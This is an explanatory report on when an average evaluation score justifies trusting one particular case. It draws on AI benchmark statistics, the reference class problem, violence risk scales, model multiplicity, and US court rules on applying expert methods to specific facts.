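# From average test results to one particular use: when an evaluation supports trust in the instance at hand

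## What does an average test score say about one particular use?

In an evaluation, someone tests a method or an AI system on many items and reports an average, such as an error rate or a percentage of correct answers. The people who then rely on the method or system must decide whether to trust it on one item that nobody tested and that is seldom average, such as a scan a radiologist has to read or a fingerprint from a door handle in a court case. In this report, the instance is the particular thing they rely on, the aggregate result is the average score, and the transfer is the step from that score to a claim about the instance.

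Suppose a system answers 9,500 of 10,000 test questions correctly, a score of 95%. Of those questions, 9,000 are routine, and the system gets 8,910 of them right (99%). The other 1,000 are unusual, and it gets 590 right (59%). The 95% score is correct for the test as a whole but misleading for either kind of question. The overall error rate is 5%, but someone with a routine question should expect an error rate of 1%, and someone with an unusual question should expect about 40%, eight times the overall rate.

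Real benchmarks, the standard sets of items on which developers test AI systems, can be just as uneven. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) examined 19 benchmarks and found that they differ widely in how evenly performance spreads across their subdomains. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims that a model is the best available, concedes that picking the model with the highest average is reasonable for many applications. It also gives a counterexample, in which a buyer chooses a chemistry tutor by its overall score on MMLU, a test that spans dozens of subjects, and ends up with a model that is weak at chemistry.

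### Three gaps between the score and the instance

Sampling error is the familiar gap. The 10,000 questions are a sample of all those somebody might have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula: if a system scores p on n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is 0.22 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.6% to 95.4%. The interval would be wider if the questions came in groups, such as several about the same passage, because answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with such groups, Miller found that accounting for them tripled the standard error.

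Repeated attempts at the same items also don't count as new items. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would give a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure was 7.3.

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of items in the test and the mix in use. Let u be the share of unusual questions. If the system still answers 59% of unusual questions and 99% of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy is 0.99(1 − u) + 0.59u, or 0.99 − 0.40u. In the test, u was 0.1 and accuracy was 95%. A help desk that receives only the questions a simpler program could not answer might have u = 0.5, where the same system would score 79%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues changed the mix of test items by pruning over-represented subdomains. Scores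 on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, moved substantially, while scores on BoolQ, a set of general yes-or-no questions, stayed comparatively steady. The formula may also fail because users may bring a third kind of question that the test lacked, in which case no reweighting of 99% and 59% gives the right figure.

Even when the test sample is enormous and its mix matches the population's exactly, individual items still differ from one another. The one at hand may be unlike the average, as it is for the person with the unusual question.

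Making the test a hundred times larger, with the same mix of questions, narrows the confidence interval to between 94.96% and 95.04%. The help desk still gets 79%, and the person with the unusual question still has a 59% chance of a correct answer. Miller gives the variance of the average score as (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n, where n is the number of questions, x is the system's expected score on a question, and σ² is the randomness in its answer to that question. A larger n shrinks the whole fraction, but Var(x), the spread between questions, is a fixed property of the population. A larger test can still help indirectly, because an evaluator with 100,000 unusual questions could divide them into narrower categories and measure each one. This requires someone to sort the questions and publish more than the average.

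### What counts as one instance

An instance may be one input and its output, such as a single scan and the system's reading of it. It may be one run of an agent, a program that pursues a task through many actions, such as clicking through a booking site. Or it may be one deployment, the system as one organisation installs it and uses it over months.

A deployment is a population of inputs, so an average is a suitable measure for it, provided that the average is for that site. If the help desk handles 1,000 questions a day, its manager would plan for 50 errors based on the test score and get 210. The system in use may also differ from the one tested. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a common chain in which evaluators score a base model's answers, a vendor builds a product on the model, people review the product's output, and the reviewed work has consequences.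 The benchmark score covers only the base model's answers. Conditions also change after the test, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give database migrations and changes in data formats as examples.

Chance also affects a single run, because many AI systems give different outputs when someone repeats the same input. Suppose the 1,000 unusual questions all call for a yes or a no. A fixed system might get the same 590 right on every run and the rest wrong. A variable system might have a 59% chance of answering each question correctly each time it is asked. Both would score about 59% on one pass through the test. Asking the fixed system again would not help, but if the variable system's runs are independent, the majority of five answers would be right about 67% of the time, and a larger vote would be right more often.

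Keller and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offer a way to tell such cases apart. In Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*,

 the tool is a statistical model that splits the variation in test results into differences between questions and inconsistency on one and the same question. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were steadier on any one question and more uneven from question to question. On judging whether a logical argument is valid, the pattern was the reverse.

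Agents show both patterns too. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, five times on each of 50 desktop computer tasks. It fully completed 87.2% of the attempts. It completed 42 tasks in all five runs and six in none, so only the other two tasks, with four successes each, had success rates near the average. *AgentLens* (2026) reports less consistent results for GLM-5.1, a mid-range model. Of 32 test points, 15 passed in all five runs, one failed in all five, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. The overall quality index barely moved between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100, so someone watching only the average would have missed this inconsistency. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time.

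Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference by scoring each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate over repeated runs, and averaging over tasks. The score is 1 for a task that always or never succeeds and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Astra's desktop results have a consistency of 0.97. An agent with an 87.2% chance of success on every task would have the same accuracy but, given enough runs, a consistency of about 0.55. The 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested on two other benchmarks had modest consistency at best.

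Five runs are few, though. A task with a true 87% chance of success would pass all five about half the time. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) instead uses one coding task, with 52 runs for each pairing under comparison, to measure how much outcomes vary on that task.

All these chances concern runs that have not happened yet. Once a run is over, its output is right or wrong, and a figure of 59% or 95% can only describe the user's uncertainty about it. If a system with a 95% record returns 31 February as a patient's date of birth, the user can see that the answer is wrong, and the record is no reason to give it a 95% chance. In *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007), Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk follow the statistician Jerzy Neyman in treating 95% confidence as a property of a procedure before it is applied to the data. Someone can safely offer odds of 19 to 1 on the prediction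 at that stage, but may want to withdraw the offer after seeing what the procedure produced. Estimating how often a system errs is therefore a different task from checking a finished output.

### Marginal and conditional probability, and exchangeability

A marginal probability averages over everything that varies between cases, while a conditional probability applies only to cases that meet a stated condition. In the opening example, the marginal probability of a correct answer is 95%, but the conditional probability is 99% for a routine question and 59% for an unusual one. The marginal probability is the weighted average of the two conditional probabilities: 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95.

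A guarantee about a weighted average allows some groups to fall below that average (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). How far a group can fall depends on its size. If a user knows only that 5% of all answers are wrong, the errors might all be in one tenth of the questions, and the system would then be 50% accurate on that tenth. If a group makes up 5% of the questions or less, the system could get every question in it wrong and still be 95% accurate overall.

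Even the marginal figure applies to a new question only under an assumption, usually exchangeability, which means that the tested questions and the new one were equally likely to appear in any order. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* illustrates this with tiles in a bag. Suppose there are 20 tiles, 19 for the tested questions and one for the new question, and the system gets exactly one of the 20 questions wrong. If every order is equally likely, the new question has a 1 in 20 chance of being the one it gets wrong.

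Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose one of two coins is picked at random and tossed twice. One coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the other lands tails 90% of the time. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads each have probability 0.09, so the order makes no difference. But the tosses are not independent, because a head on the first toss raises the probability of a head on the second from 50% to 82%.

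Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. The help desk's questions are not a random sample from the pool the evaluators used, because another program has already removed most of the easy ones. Even where exchangeability holds, it may not give the user the probability they need. The 1 in 20 applies to a question nobody has looked at. Once the user sees that a question is unusual, they need the probability given that fact, which exchangeability alone does not provide.

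So the 95% score applies to a particular question only if, at a minimum, the question comes from the population that the evaluators sampled and nothing the user can find out about it suggests that it is harder than average. Deciding which of the question's features should count is known as the reference class problem, the reference class being the group of similar instances whose record one uses to judge this one. It is also a practical problem for anyone who writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

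More testing of the same kind may not settle the question. Reynolds borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but also fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, a string of correct answers on a legal test fits both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at legal questions that come with the relevant text attached". More questions in the same format cannot distinguish between the two, but the difference matters to a lawyer who needs the system to find the text. Choosing between them, and so applying the average result to a particular use, requires further premises that the score does not supply.

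## Does a single instance have a reliability of its own?

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. In a test on 10,000 images, the system misread 500 (5%). These included 96 of the 800 images from portable machines (12%) and 30 of the 1,500 images of patients under 30 (2%). A radiologist now has the system's reading of a new image of a 24-year-old, taken with a portable machine. The image belongs to all three groups, so its error rate could be 5%, 12% or 2%, depending on which group the radiologist looks up.

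Sampling error doesn't explain the spread. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 14% for portable machines and from about 1.4% to 2.8% for patients under 30.

The test included too few images with both features to give a precise error rate for them. There were 12, and the system misread one. That is a rate of 8%, with an interval from about 1% to 35%, which includes both 2% and 12%. To measure a rate of 8% to within two percentage points, the hospital would need about 700 such images. Since only 12 in every 10,000 images have both features, it would have to collect about 590,000 images to come across that many by chance. Taking account of the patient's sex, weight and medical history would narrow the group further. If each further feature halves the group, ten features reduce 10,000 images to about ten. A full enough description fits only the new image, for which there is no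 record of the system's performance.

This is the reference class problem, which the English logician John Venn described in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Venn observed that every thing or event has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. He imagined that nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, belongs to both classes, so the two statistics support opposite conclusions about whether he should go. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, observed that different classes give different probabilities for the same event, and proposed using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics.

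Reichenbach's rule favours the 800 portable images over the full 10,000, because the smaller group lies inside the larger. The rule doesn't settle whether to use portable machines or patients under 30, since neither group contains the other and their overlap is too small to use. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) define the reference class problem as this situation, where an individual belongs to two classes with different rates and neither class contains the other.

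They illustrate it with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of the 1,000 were boy scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% judging by the whole crowd, 10% judging by the scouts and 33% judging by the Canadians. A larger sample would not help, because the data already include everyone at the rodeo. These particular numbers do imply that Alfred paid, because nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make 11, but only 10 people paid, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian. If 11 people had paid, the numbers would not settle whether Alfred was one of them.

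As Alfred's case suggests, one can sometimes learn more by combining groups than by picking one. In the X-ray test, the odds of an error were 2.6 times higher for portable machines than for the test as a whole, and 2.6 times lower for patients under 30. If the two effects multiply, they cancel, and the estimate for the new image is 5%. But perhaps young patients get a bedside X-ray only when they are too ill to stand, and their images are as hard to read as anyone's. Twelve images are too few to rule that out. Roth and Tolbert argue that machine learning in general faces the same problem, because training a model amounts to an automatic search for groupings.

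### Does another definition of probability help?

The problem is most obvious for frequentists, who define a probability as a rate within some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the main rival interpretations also face it. The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, but the count depends on how one lists them. Two coins can land in three ways if one counts only the number of heads, or in four if the order matters. On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how far some evidence supports a statement, so one has to choose the evidence. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is a physical tendency of a set-up to produce a result, so one has to say which features belong to the set-up.

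Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. If beliefs need only be consistent with one another, the radiologist may believe the error rate is 2%, 12% or 60% without choosing a reference class. Hájek objects that such an account gives no reason to let probabilities guide action. Once subjectivists add that beliefs should match the evidence, they again face the question of which evidence to use. The 2023 article *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* likewise argues that reading individual probabilities as beliefs instead of propensities solves nothing until one knows which objective facts should constrain the beliefs.

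Hájek himself proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion. On this view, there is one probability of error given a portable machine and another given a patient under 30, and no unconditional probability underlies them. Hájek concedes that the radiologist must still decide which of the two to act on.

### What an individual risk could be

In *On Individual Risk*, the Cambridge statistician Philip Dawid (2014) reviews the candidate accounts of individual risk and finds propensities of little use. A lump of arsenic may have a propensity to kill whoever eats it, but nobody has a way to measure the propensity of a single event except by counting what happens in similar ones.

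Dawid, following earlier work, uses a less demanding idea called an expert assignment. A number is an expert assignment for an event if a person who started out ignorant, and then learned only that number, ought to adopt it as their own probability. A group's failure rate can qualify, so no human expert is needed. But several numbers can qualify for the same event. For example, the risk that Karl, a student, will fail a statistics exam could be estimated from his failure rate on all his other exams or from the failure rate of all the other students in statistics. For someone who knows nothing that distinguishes the students or the exams from one another, each rate would be a proper expert assignment if learned alone, and the two will usually differ.

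It is hard to see why the rate at which Karl would fail this same exam over many repeated attempts should count as his true risk on the first, since that rate is a product of the repetitions. In Dawid's example, each failure lowers Karl's confidence and each pass restores it. An urn with one red ball and one green ball behaves in the same way if, after each draw, someone returns the ball and adds another of its colour. The chance of red on the first draw is one half. Over many draws the share of reds settles, but it may settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending largely on the early draws.

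Most events are never repeated. Dawid's example is the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer can match Sam to others by age, sex and smoking, then by diet and exercise. The group's death rate might settle on a final value as the matching improves, but Dawid sees little evidence for this. Such evidence would be hard to gather because the group shrinks until only Sam is left.

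Dawid then works in the opposite direction, starting with a forecast for each individual and asking what group data can reveal about the forecasts. If a weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 30% of them. That test is too easy, because a forecaster who always says 50% will pass it if it rains every second day. The same forecaster would fail if someone checked the odd-numbered days separately. The strictest version checks every subset of days that one could pick out using the forecaster's information. Two forecasters who use the same information and both pass this version must give the same forecasts in the long run.

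That comes close to an objective individual risk, but Dawid points out that the agreement holds only in the limit, so one could change the forecasts for any finite number of days without failing the test. No forecasting method can guarantee a pass. The forecasts also depend on the information available. Someone who learns the wind speed may divide the days with a 40% chance of rain into some with 10% and others with 70%, averaging 40%, and both sets of forecasts can be valid. Dawid tentatively concludes that a risk for one person is a considered bet, based on what one knows, by someone whose earlier bets have stood up to such tests. He adds in a footnote that there are no objective individual risks against which to score the bet.

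### The dispute over violence risk scales

Psychiatrists and courts had been arguing about a practical version of this question. They use actuarial scales to estimate how likely an offender is to be violent again. One of these, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts people by score into nine categories. Its developers had data on 618 offenders followed for up to ten years. None of the 11 people in the lowest category committed another violent act. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 (35%) did, and in the highest, all nine did.

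In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke published a 95% interval for the group and another for an individual in each category. For the fifth category, the group interval ran from 27% to 44% and the individual interval from 3% to 91%. They concluded that, for individuals, the margins of error left the test results "virtually meaningless". Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, answered that the individual intervals were meaningless.

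Both intervals come from a formula that the statistician E. B. Wilson published in 1927. If a share θ of n people reoffend, the interval is

(θ + z²/2n ± z√(θ(1 − θ)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the group, Hart and colleagues set n to 116. For the individual they left θ at 0.35 and set n to 1, which describes a sample of one person, 35% of whom reoffended.

Imrey and Dawid point out that the formula fails for a sample of one even when the data are real. A single person who doesn't reoffend gives an interval from 0% to 79%, and one who does gives 21% to 100%. If the true risk is 20%, the second result occurs a fifth of the time and its interval excludes the true risk, so the real coverage is 80%, not 95%. Their more basic objection is that data on a category describe the category's average, and changing n doesn't change that. A small sample only measures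 the same average badly.

An example from Hart and colleagues shows the mistake. A player draws one card from a full deck and wins unless it is a diamond. For a single draw, their method puts an interval of 12% to 99% around the 75% chance of winning. The 75% is known from the make-up of the deck, so the player is unsure only about whether the next card will be a diamond. As Dawid notes, the success rate on one draw can only be 0% or 100%, which an interval can't usefully describe.

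Imrey and Dawid show that no formula can determine individual risks from data with only one outcome per person. If everyone in a category has a 60% risk of reoffending, a random sample of two people has a 0.36 chance of containing two reoffenders, 0.48 of containing one, and 0.16 of containing none. These chances are the same if 60% of the category are certain to reoffend and the other 40% never will. The same holds for samples of any size, as long as each person contributes one outcome. Only repeated observations of the same people could distinguish the two cases, as they can for migraines or epileptic seizures.

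A tester can observe an AI system repeatedly by running it on the same X-ray many times. But the tester must know the correct reading to count the errors, and a radiologist who already knew it would not need the system.

Imrey and Dawid also found that Hart and colleagues had made the group intervals wider than necessary by treating each category in isolation. They assumed instead that risk rises smoothly from one category to the next, and got an interval of 27% to 35% for the fifth category and five clearly distinct levels of risk where Hart and colleagues had found three. But this assumption moves some estimates away from the observed rates. The observed 35% for the fifth category is at the very top of the new interval, and the new interval for the highest category is 76% to 89%, although all nine people in it reoffended.

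Imrey and Dawid are right about the calculation, and the figure of 3% to 91% should be dropped. Hart and colleagues were right that a court can't use the 35% to predict what one person will do, and the data don't show whether the people in the category resemble one another. Imrey and Dawid accept this, and call the 35% an individualized risk, meaning a group's risk applied to one member. They add that such a figure can still be useful. If courts detain more people from the high categories and fewer from the low ones, violence falls, even though nobody can say which detentions prevented it. This argument supports the scales as a policy, but it doesn't help a prisoner in the fifth category who would never have reoffended.

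### Equally accurate models that disagree

Imrey and Dawid also concede that two risk scales may classify the same person differently, with no objective reason available to prefer either. Machine learning researchers call it predictive multiplicity when several models are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals.

Suppose the hospital buys a second X-ray system that is also wrong on 5% of images, and both systems answer only yes or no. They may disagree on as many as 10% of the images. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and since they make equally many errors, each is right in half of the disagreements. The images on which they disagree form a reference class, just as images that share any other feature do, so if the systems disagree about the new image, the error rate to use for either one is 50%.

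Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turned this into a general procedure for models that predict probabilities. Suppose the hospital has two models of how likely the original system is to misread an image. One uses only the machine type and predicts 12% for portable machines and 4.4% for the rest. The other uses only the patient's age and predicts 2% for patients under 30 and 5.5% for everyone else. Their average squared errors are almost equal, at 0.0471 and 0.0473. If a disagreement is any difference above three percentage points, the models disagree about all 800 portable images and no others. The age model predicts an average error rate of 5.5% on those images. If the original system again misreads 12% of portable images in a fresh test set, the age model's predictions for them are too low on average, and the hospital can add 6.5 points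 to each one. This correction lowers the age model's average squared error by 0.08 × 0.065², or about 0.0003, which makes it slightly more accurate than the machine model.

This works for any two models. If they differ by more than ε on a share α of cases, then one of them gives the higher prediction on at least half of that share. Over those cases their average predictions are at least ε apart, so the true rate must be at least ε/2 away from one of those averages. Correcting that model lowers its squared error by at least (α/2)(ε/2)², or αε²/8. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop, and they stop only when the models differ by more than ε on less than a share α of cases. So if two equally good models disagree widely, at least one of them can be improved.

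Even after the correction, the age model gives the new X-ray an error rate of 8.5%, while the machine model still gives it 12%. The models remain more than three points apart only for young patients on portable machines, who account for 0.12% of images, too few to trigger another correction if α is 1%. Roth and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom the reconciled models still disagree. They admit that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They reply that few people are in his position, so an institution can send such cases to a panel of experts or give Kasey the benefit of the doubt.

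A small difference can still change a decision. If the hospital orders a second reading whenever the predicted error rate exceeds 10%, the two models lead to different actions on the new image. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension, by Du and colleagues, that makes models agree on the best action as well as on the prediction.

Agreement between two models also doesn't prove that they are right, since both may ignore the same important feature. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose at random, before time began, which half of the days would certainly be wet. We couldn't distinguish these worlds from any record of the weather. The procedure may also need a lot of data. Roth and colleagues show that a sample on the order of 1/(α³ε²) is enough, leaving out logarithmic factors, and call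 this remarkably small because it doesn't grow with the complexity of the models. For α of 10% and ε of ten points, that is 100,000. For Kasey's case, with 1% and one point, it is 10 billion, though this is a worst-case guarantee and an actual pair of models may need far less.

As Roth and Tolbert later pointed out, statistics alone can reduce the reference class problem for predictions about many people, but the problem remains for a single person.

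### What "reliable for this instance" can mean

Someone who calls the X-ray system reliable for the new image can support that claim with a local error rate, which is the error rate among tested items that resemble this one in stated respects, and a defence of the choice of those respects. They can't determine the system's reliability by examining the image alone.

The radiologist might use the 12% error rate from the 800 portable images. The rate for young patients is lower, but only 12 of those 1,500 images came from portable machines, so it is little evidence of how the system performs on portable images. The 12% rate has a similar weakness, since only 12 of the 800 portable images showed young patients. The radiologist therefore needs a reason besides the counts to choose between the two rates. The radiologist might know that blur from portable machines causes most of the errors and is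 as common with 24-year-old patients as with 70-year-olds. Or missing a pneumonia might be so much worse than doing an unnecessary second reading that the radiologist should use the highest defensible rate.

How many features to include is a matter of judgement. Dawid describes using fewer as giving up incisiveness for robustness, because the rate is then less specific to the case but can be checked against more data. The hospital can test its practice by collecting all the images to which it assigned a rate of 12% and checking whether the system misread about 12% of them, first overall and then, for example, among women or at weekends. A failure would discredit the way the hospital assigns rates, while a pass would support it in general but leave open whether the hospital had overlooked something about this patient.

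Dawid suggests that a statute could fix which characteristics courts take into account. An individual who thought the assessment had left out something relevant could then appeal, but would have to make the case for including it. A hospital could do the same, using the 12% figure for portable machines unless a radiologist shows why a particular image needs a different one.

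## What do courts ask before a general method is applied to particular facts?

US federal judges decide case by case whether an expert may apply general knowledge to the dispute in front of them. They have no statute of the kind Dawid suggests, which would fix the characteristics a court should take into account. They apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and much of their current reading of it comes from three Supreme Court decisions of the 1990s. The judge decides only whether the jury may hear the expert, and the jury then decides how much of the testimony to believe.

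### Fit

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the families of two children with birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug the mothers had taken for nausea in pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, and found none in which Bendectin caused malformations. The families' experts relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure, and unpublished reanalyses of the published data. The lower courts excluded these experts because their methods lacked general acceptance among scientists, the usual test since the 1920s. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 had replaced that test. Judges may still consider general acceptance, but they should also consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, and what its error rate is.

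Those questions are about a method in general. The Court also required what it called fit, a valid connection between the expert's evidence and the question the court must decide. In its example, astronomers can establish that the moon was full on a certain night. This helps a jury decide whether the night was dark, but not whether someone was unusually likely to behave irrationally, unless there are good grounds for linking a full moon to such behaviour. The astronomy is equally sound in both cases, but the claim about behaviour also needs support from research on people, which more precise astronomy can't provide.

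Fit can also fail in more ordinary cases. Suppose an examiner correctly matches the print on a door handle to a defendant who admits visiting the house a week before the burglary. The dispute is about when the defendant touched the handle, and a method for identifying whose finger left a print can't establish that, however low its error rate.

### The analytical gap

Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia, had worked with a coolant containing PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, and blamed them for his lung cancer. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. Joiner was an adult human with a much smaller exposure and a different type of cancer. The experts also cited four studies of people. Of the three studies of workers, one was by researchers who had declined to blame PCBs, another found an excess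 of lung cancer deaths that was not statistically significant, and the third was of workers exposed to mineral oil. The fourth study was of people in Japan who had eaten toxic rice oil and had been exposed to other possible carcinogens besides PCBs.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when the "analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion is too great. The expert's assurance that the conclusion follows is not enough. Justice Stevens, dissenting in part, objected to judging the studies one at a time. The experts had weighed all the evidence together, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does when assessing risks, and several studies may jointly support a conclusion that none supports alone. The Court also told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only for abuse of discretion. Two trial judges could therefore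 take opposite views of the same gap, and an appeals court could let both rulings stand.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the expert, a tyre engineer named Dennis Carlson, had examined the actual tyre in dispute. It had blown out on Patrick Carmichael's minivan, and a passenger died in the crash. The tread had worn from 11/32 of an inch to nothing in places, and the tyre had at least two badly repaired punctures. Carlson nevertheless blamed a defect in its design or manufacture. His method was to look for four signs of driving on an underinflated or overloaded tyre, such as extra wear along the edges of the tread. If he found fewer than two, he concluded that the tyre was defective. On this tyre he found traces of all four, but he dismissed each as too slight to count.

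The Court accepted that an expert may learn something by looking at a tyre and feeling it. It said the issue was whether Carlson could reasonably use his approach to work out why the tread had come off this particular tyre. Carlson could not say whether the tyre had covered 10,000 miles or 50,000. There was also no indication that other experts used his two-out-of-four rule, or that they normally drew such fine distinctions between significant and insignificant wear. The rule might have worked well on tyres with obvious signs of misuse, or with none, and still have been of little use on a tyre where every sign was faint.

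### Reliable application

A 2000 amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 added what is now Rule 702(d), which required the party calling an expert to show that the expert had reliably applied the method to the facts of the case. A 2023 amendment moved the focus from the expert's conduct to the opinion, which must now reflect a reliable application. For example, an examiner might follow every step correctly but then tell the jury that a match is 100% certain, which none of the steps supports.

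The 2023 amendment also wrote the standard of proof into the rule's text. The party offering the evidence must persuade the judge that it more likely than not meets each requirement. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, reports that many courts and litigants had been treating the requirements as questions of how much weight the evidence deserves, which the jury decides (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). "More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the method and its application were reliable. It doesn't set a maximum error rate, so a method that errs one time in ten could pass.

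Evidence can pass on fit and fail on reliable application, or the reverse, though courts often treat the two as one question. The print in the burglary case fails on fit although the examiner did everything correctly. If the dispute were about who had touched the handle, the match would fit, but an examiner who had mixed up two suspects' cards would have applied the method unreliably. The committee behind the 2000 amendment recognised the difference when it noted that an expert may explain general principles to a jury without applying them to the facts. Such testimony must still fit the case, although there is no application to check.

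### The PCAST report and the Justice Department's reply

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama, made a similar distinction in a 2016 report on forensic methods that compare features, such as fingerprints or the marks on bullets. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with a measured error rate. PCAST matched this to Rule 702(c), which requires reliable methods. Validity as applied means the method was applied reliably in the case at hand, which PCAST matched to Rule 702(d).

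For validity as applied, PCAST wanted evidence that the examiner could use the method, ideally from realistic proficiency tests, and had used it properly. It also wanted examiners to report the error rates from the validation studies, show that their samples were relevant to the facts of the case, and claim no more than the studies supported. For example, an examiner with a smudged partial fingerprint could not rely only on a study of clear, complete ones.

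Both of PCAST's terms differ from fit. In the disciplines it reviewed, the question hardly changes from case to case. It is whether two samples come from the same source. A study of clear prints is therefore relevant to the dispute over the smudged print, but its error rate may be wrong for that print. PCAST dealt with the difference between the samples under validity as applied. A judge could also treat it as an analytical gap, as in *Joiner*. Lawyers have since fought over it in cases about DNA mixtures, where the validation data may not cover a sample like the one at issue.

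The Justice Department rejected PCAST's advice on admissibility as soon as the report came out, and published a fuller reply in January 2021. PCAST had treated pattern comparison as a kind of metrology, the science of measurement. The Department disagreed, arguing that examiners make visual judgements and don't measure a quantity. It also denied that only studies meeting PCAST's fixed list of design criteria can validate a method. For methods that depend on human judgement, PCAST had insisted on establishing error rates through "black-box" studies, in which many examiners judge samples whose true source the researchers know. The Department replied that such studies are not the only source of evidence about error, and that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case in a discipline.

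The Department has a point about error rates. For fingerprints, PCAST relied on two black-box studies and put the upper limit on the false-match rate at 1 in 306 from one and 1 in 18 from the other. Those limits differ by a factor of 17, so a court can't assume that either holds for a given examiner and print. But the prosecution can't infer from this that its own examiner's rate is lower. It would need other evidence, such as that examiner's results on prints of similar quality. Years of casework are weak evidence, because an examiner seldom finds out which matches were wrong.

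### Evidence about groups and evidence about one person

Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, argue that judges should first ask whether an expert is giving framework or diagnostic evidence. Framework evidence describes groups, such as the conditions that tend to produce false confessions. Diagnostic evidence addresses whether the case at hand is an instance of the general pattern, such as whether this suspect confessed falsely. The same expert may give both kinds.

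In the main example, a woman with breast cancer sues a doctor for not recommending a mammogram. The doctor's expert reports research that the best age for the test is between 40 and 50. The woman is 38. Her expert knows the research but has seen hundreds of patients, some with histories like hers, and says the doctor should have recommended the test when she was 35. The doctor's expert is offering framework evidence, which a judge can assess by examining the research and asking whether it is relevant to a woman of her age. The woman's expert is offering diagnostic evidence, so the judge also has to ask what in her history justifies an exception and whether the expert can reliably recognise one.

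Faigman and colleagues contend that courts should apply different standards when admitting framework and diagnostic evidence, and that judges have largely overlooked this. Some courts confine experts to general findings while others let them give an opinion on the individual, usually without explaining why. Diagnostic evidence depends on framework evidence, because nobody can show that a case is an instance of a pattern without first showing that the pattern exists. But a jury can hear sound framework evidence without any diagnostic evidence. It must then decide for itself whether the person in front of it is typical, which may be harder for jurors than for the expert.

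### Relative risk and the cause of one person's illness

Some courts have a rule that appears to draw a conclusion about an individual from group data by arithmetic alone. Suppose 1,000 workers handle a chemical and 30 of them develop a disease within 20 years. Among 1,000 workers who never handled it but are otherwise alike, 10 develop the disease in the same period. The relative risk is 30/10, or 3. Without the chemical, the first group would have had about 10 cases, so 20 of its 30 cases are excess, a share of (3 − 1)/3, or 67%. For any relative risk RR above 1, the excess share is (RR − 1)/RR, which exceeds one half exactly when RR exceeds 2. A plaintiff in a civil case must show that the chemical more likely than not caused the disease. The argument concludes that a sick worker should win if the relative risk is above 2 and lose if it is below.

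The appeals court applied this rule to the families in *Daubert* when their case returned in 1995. It held that they needed evidence that Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of birth defects, and treated the lack of it as a failure of fit. A study showing a smaller increase would have addressed a different question from the one at issue under California law. However, the court allowed that a plaintiff might combine a relative risk below 2 with other evidence about the individual.

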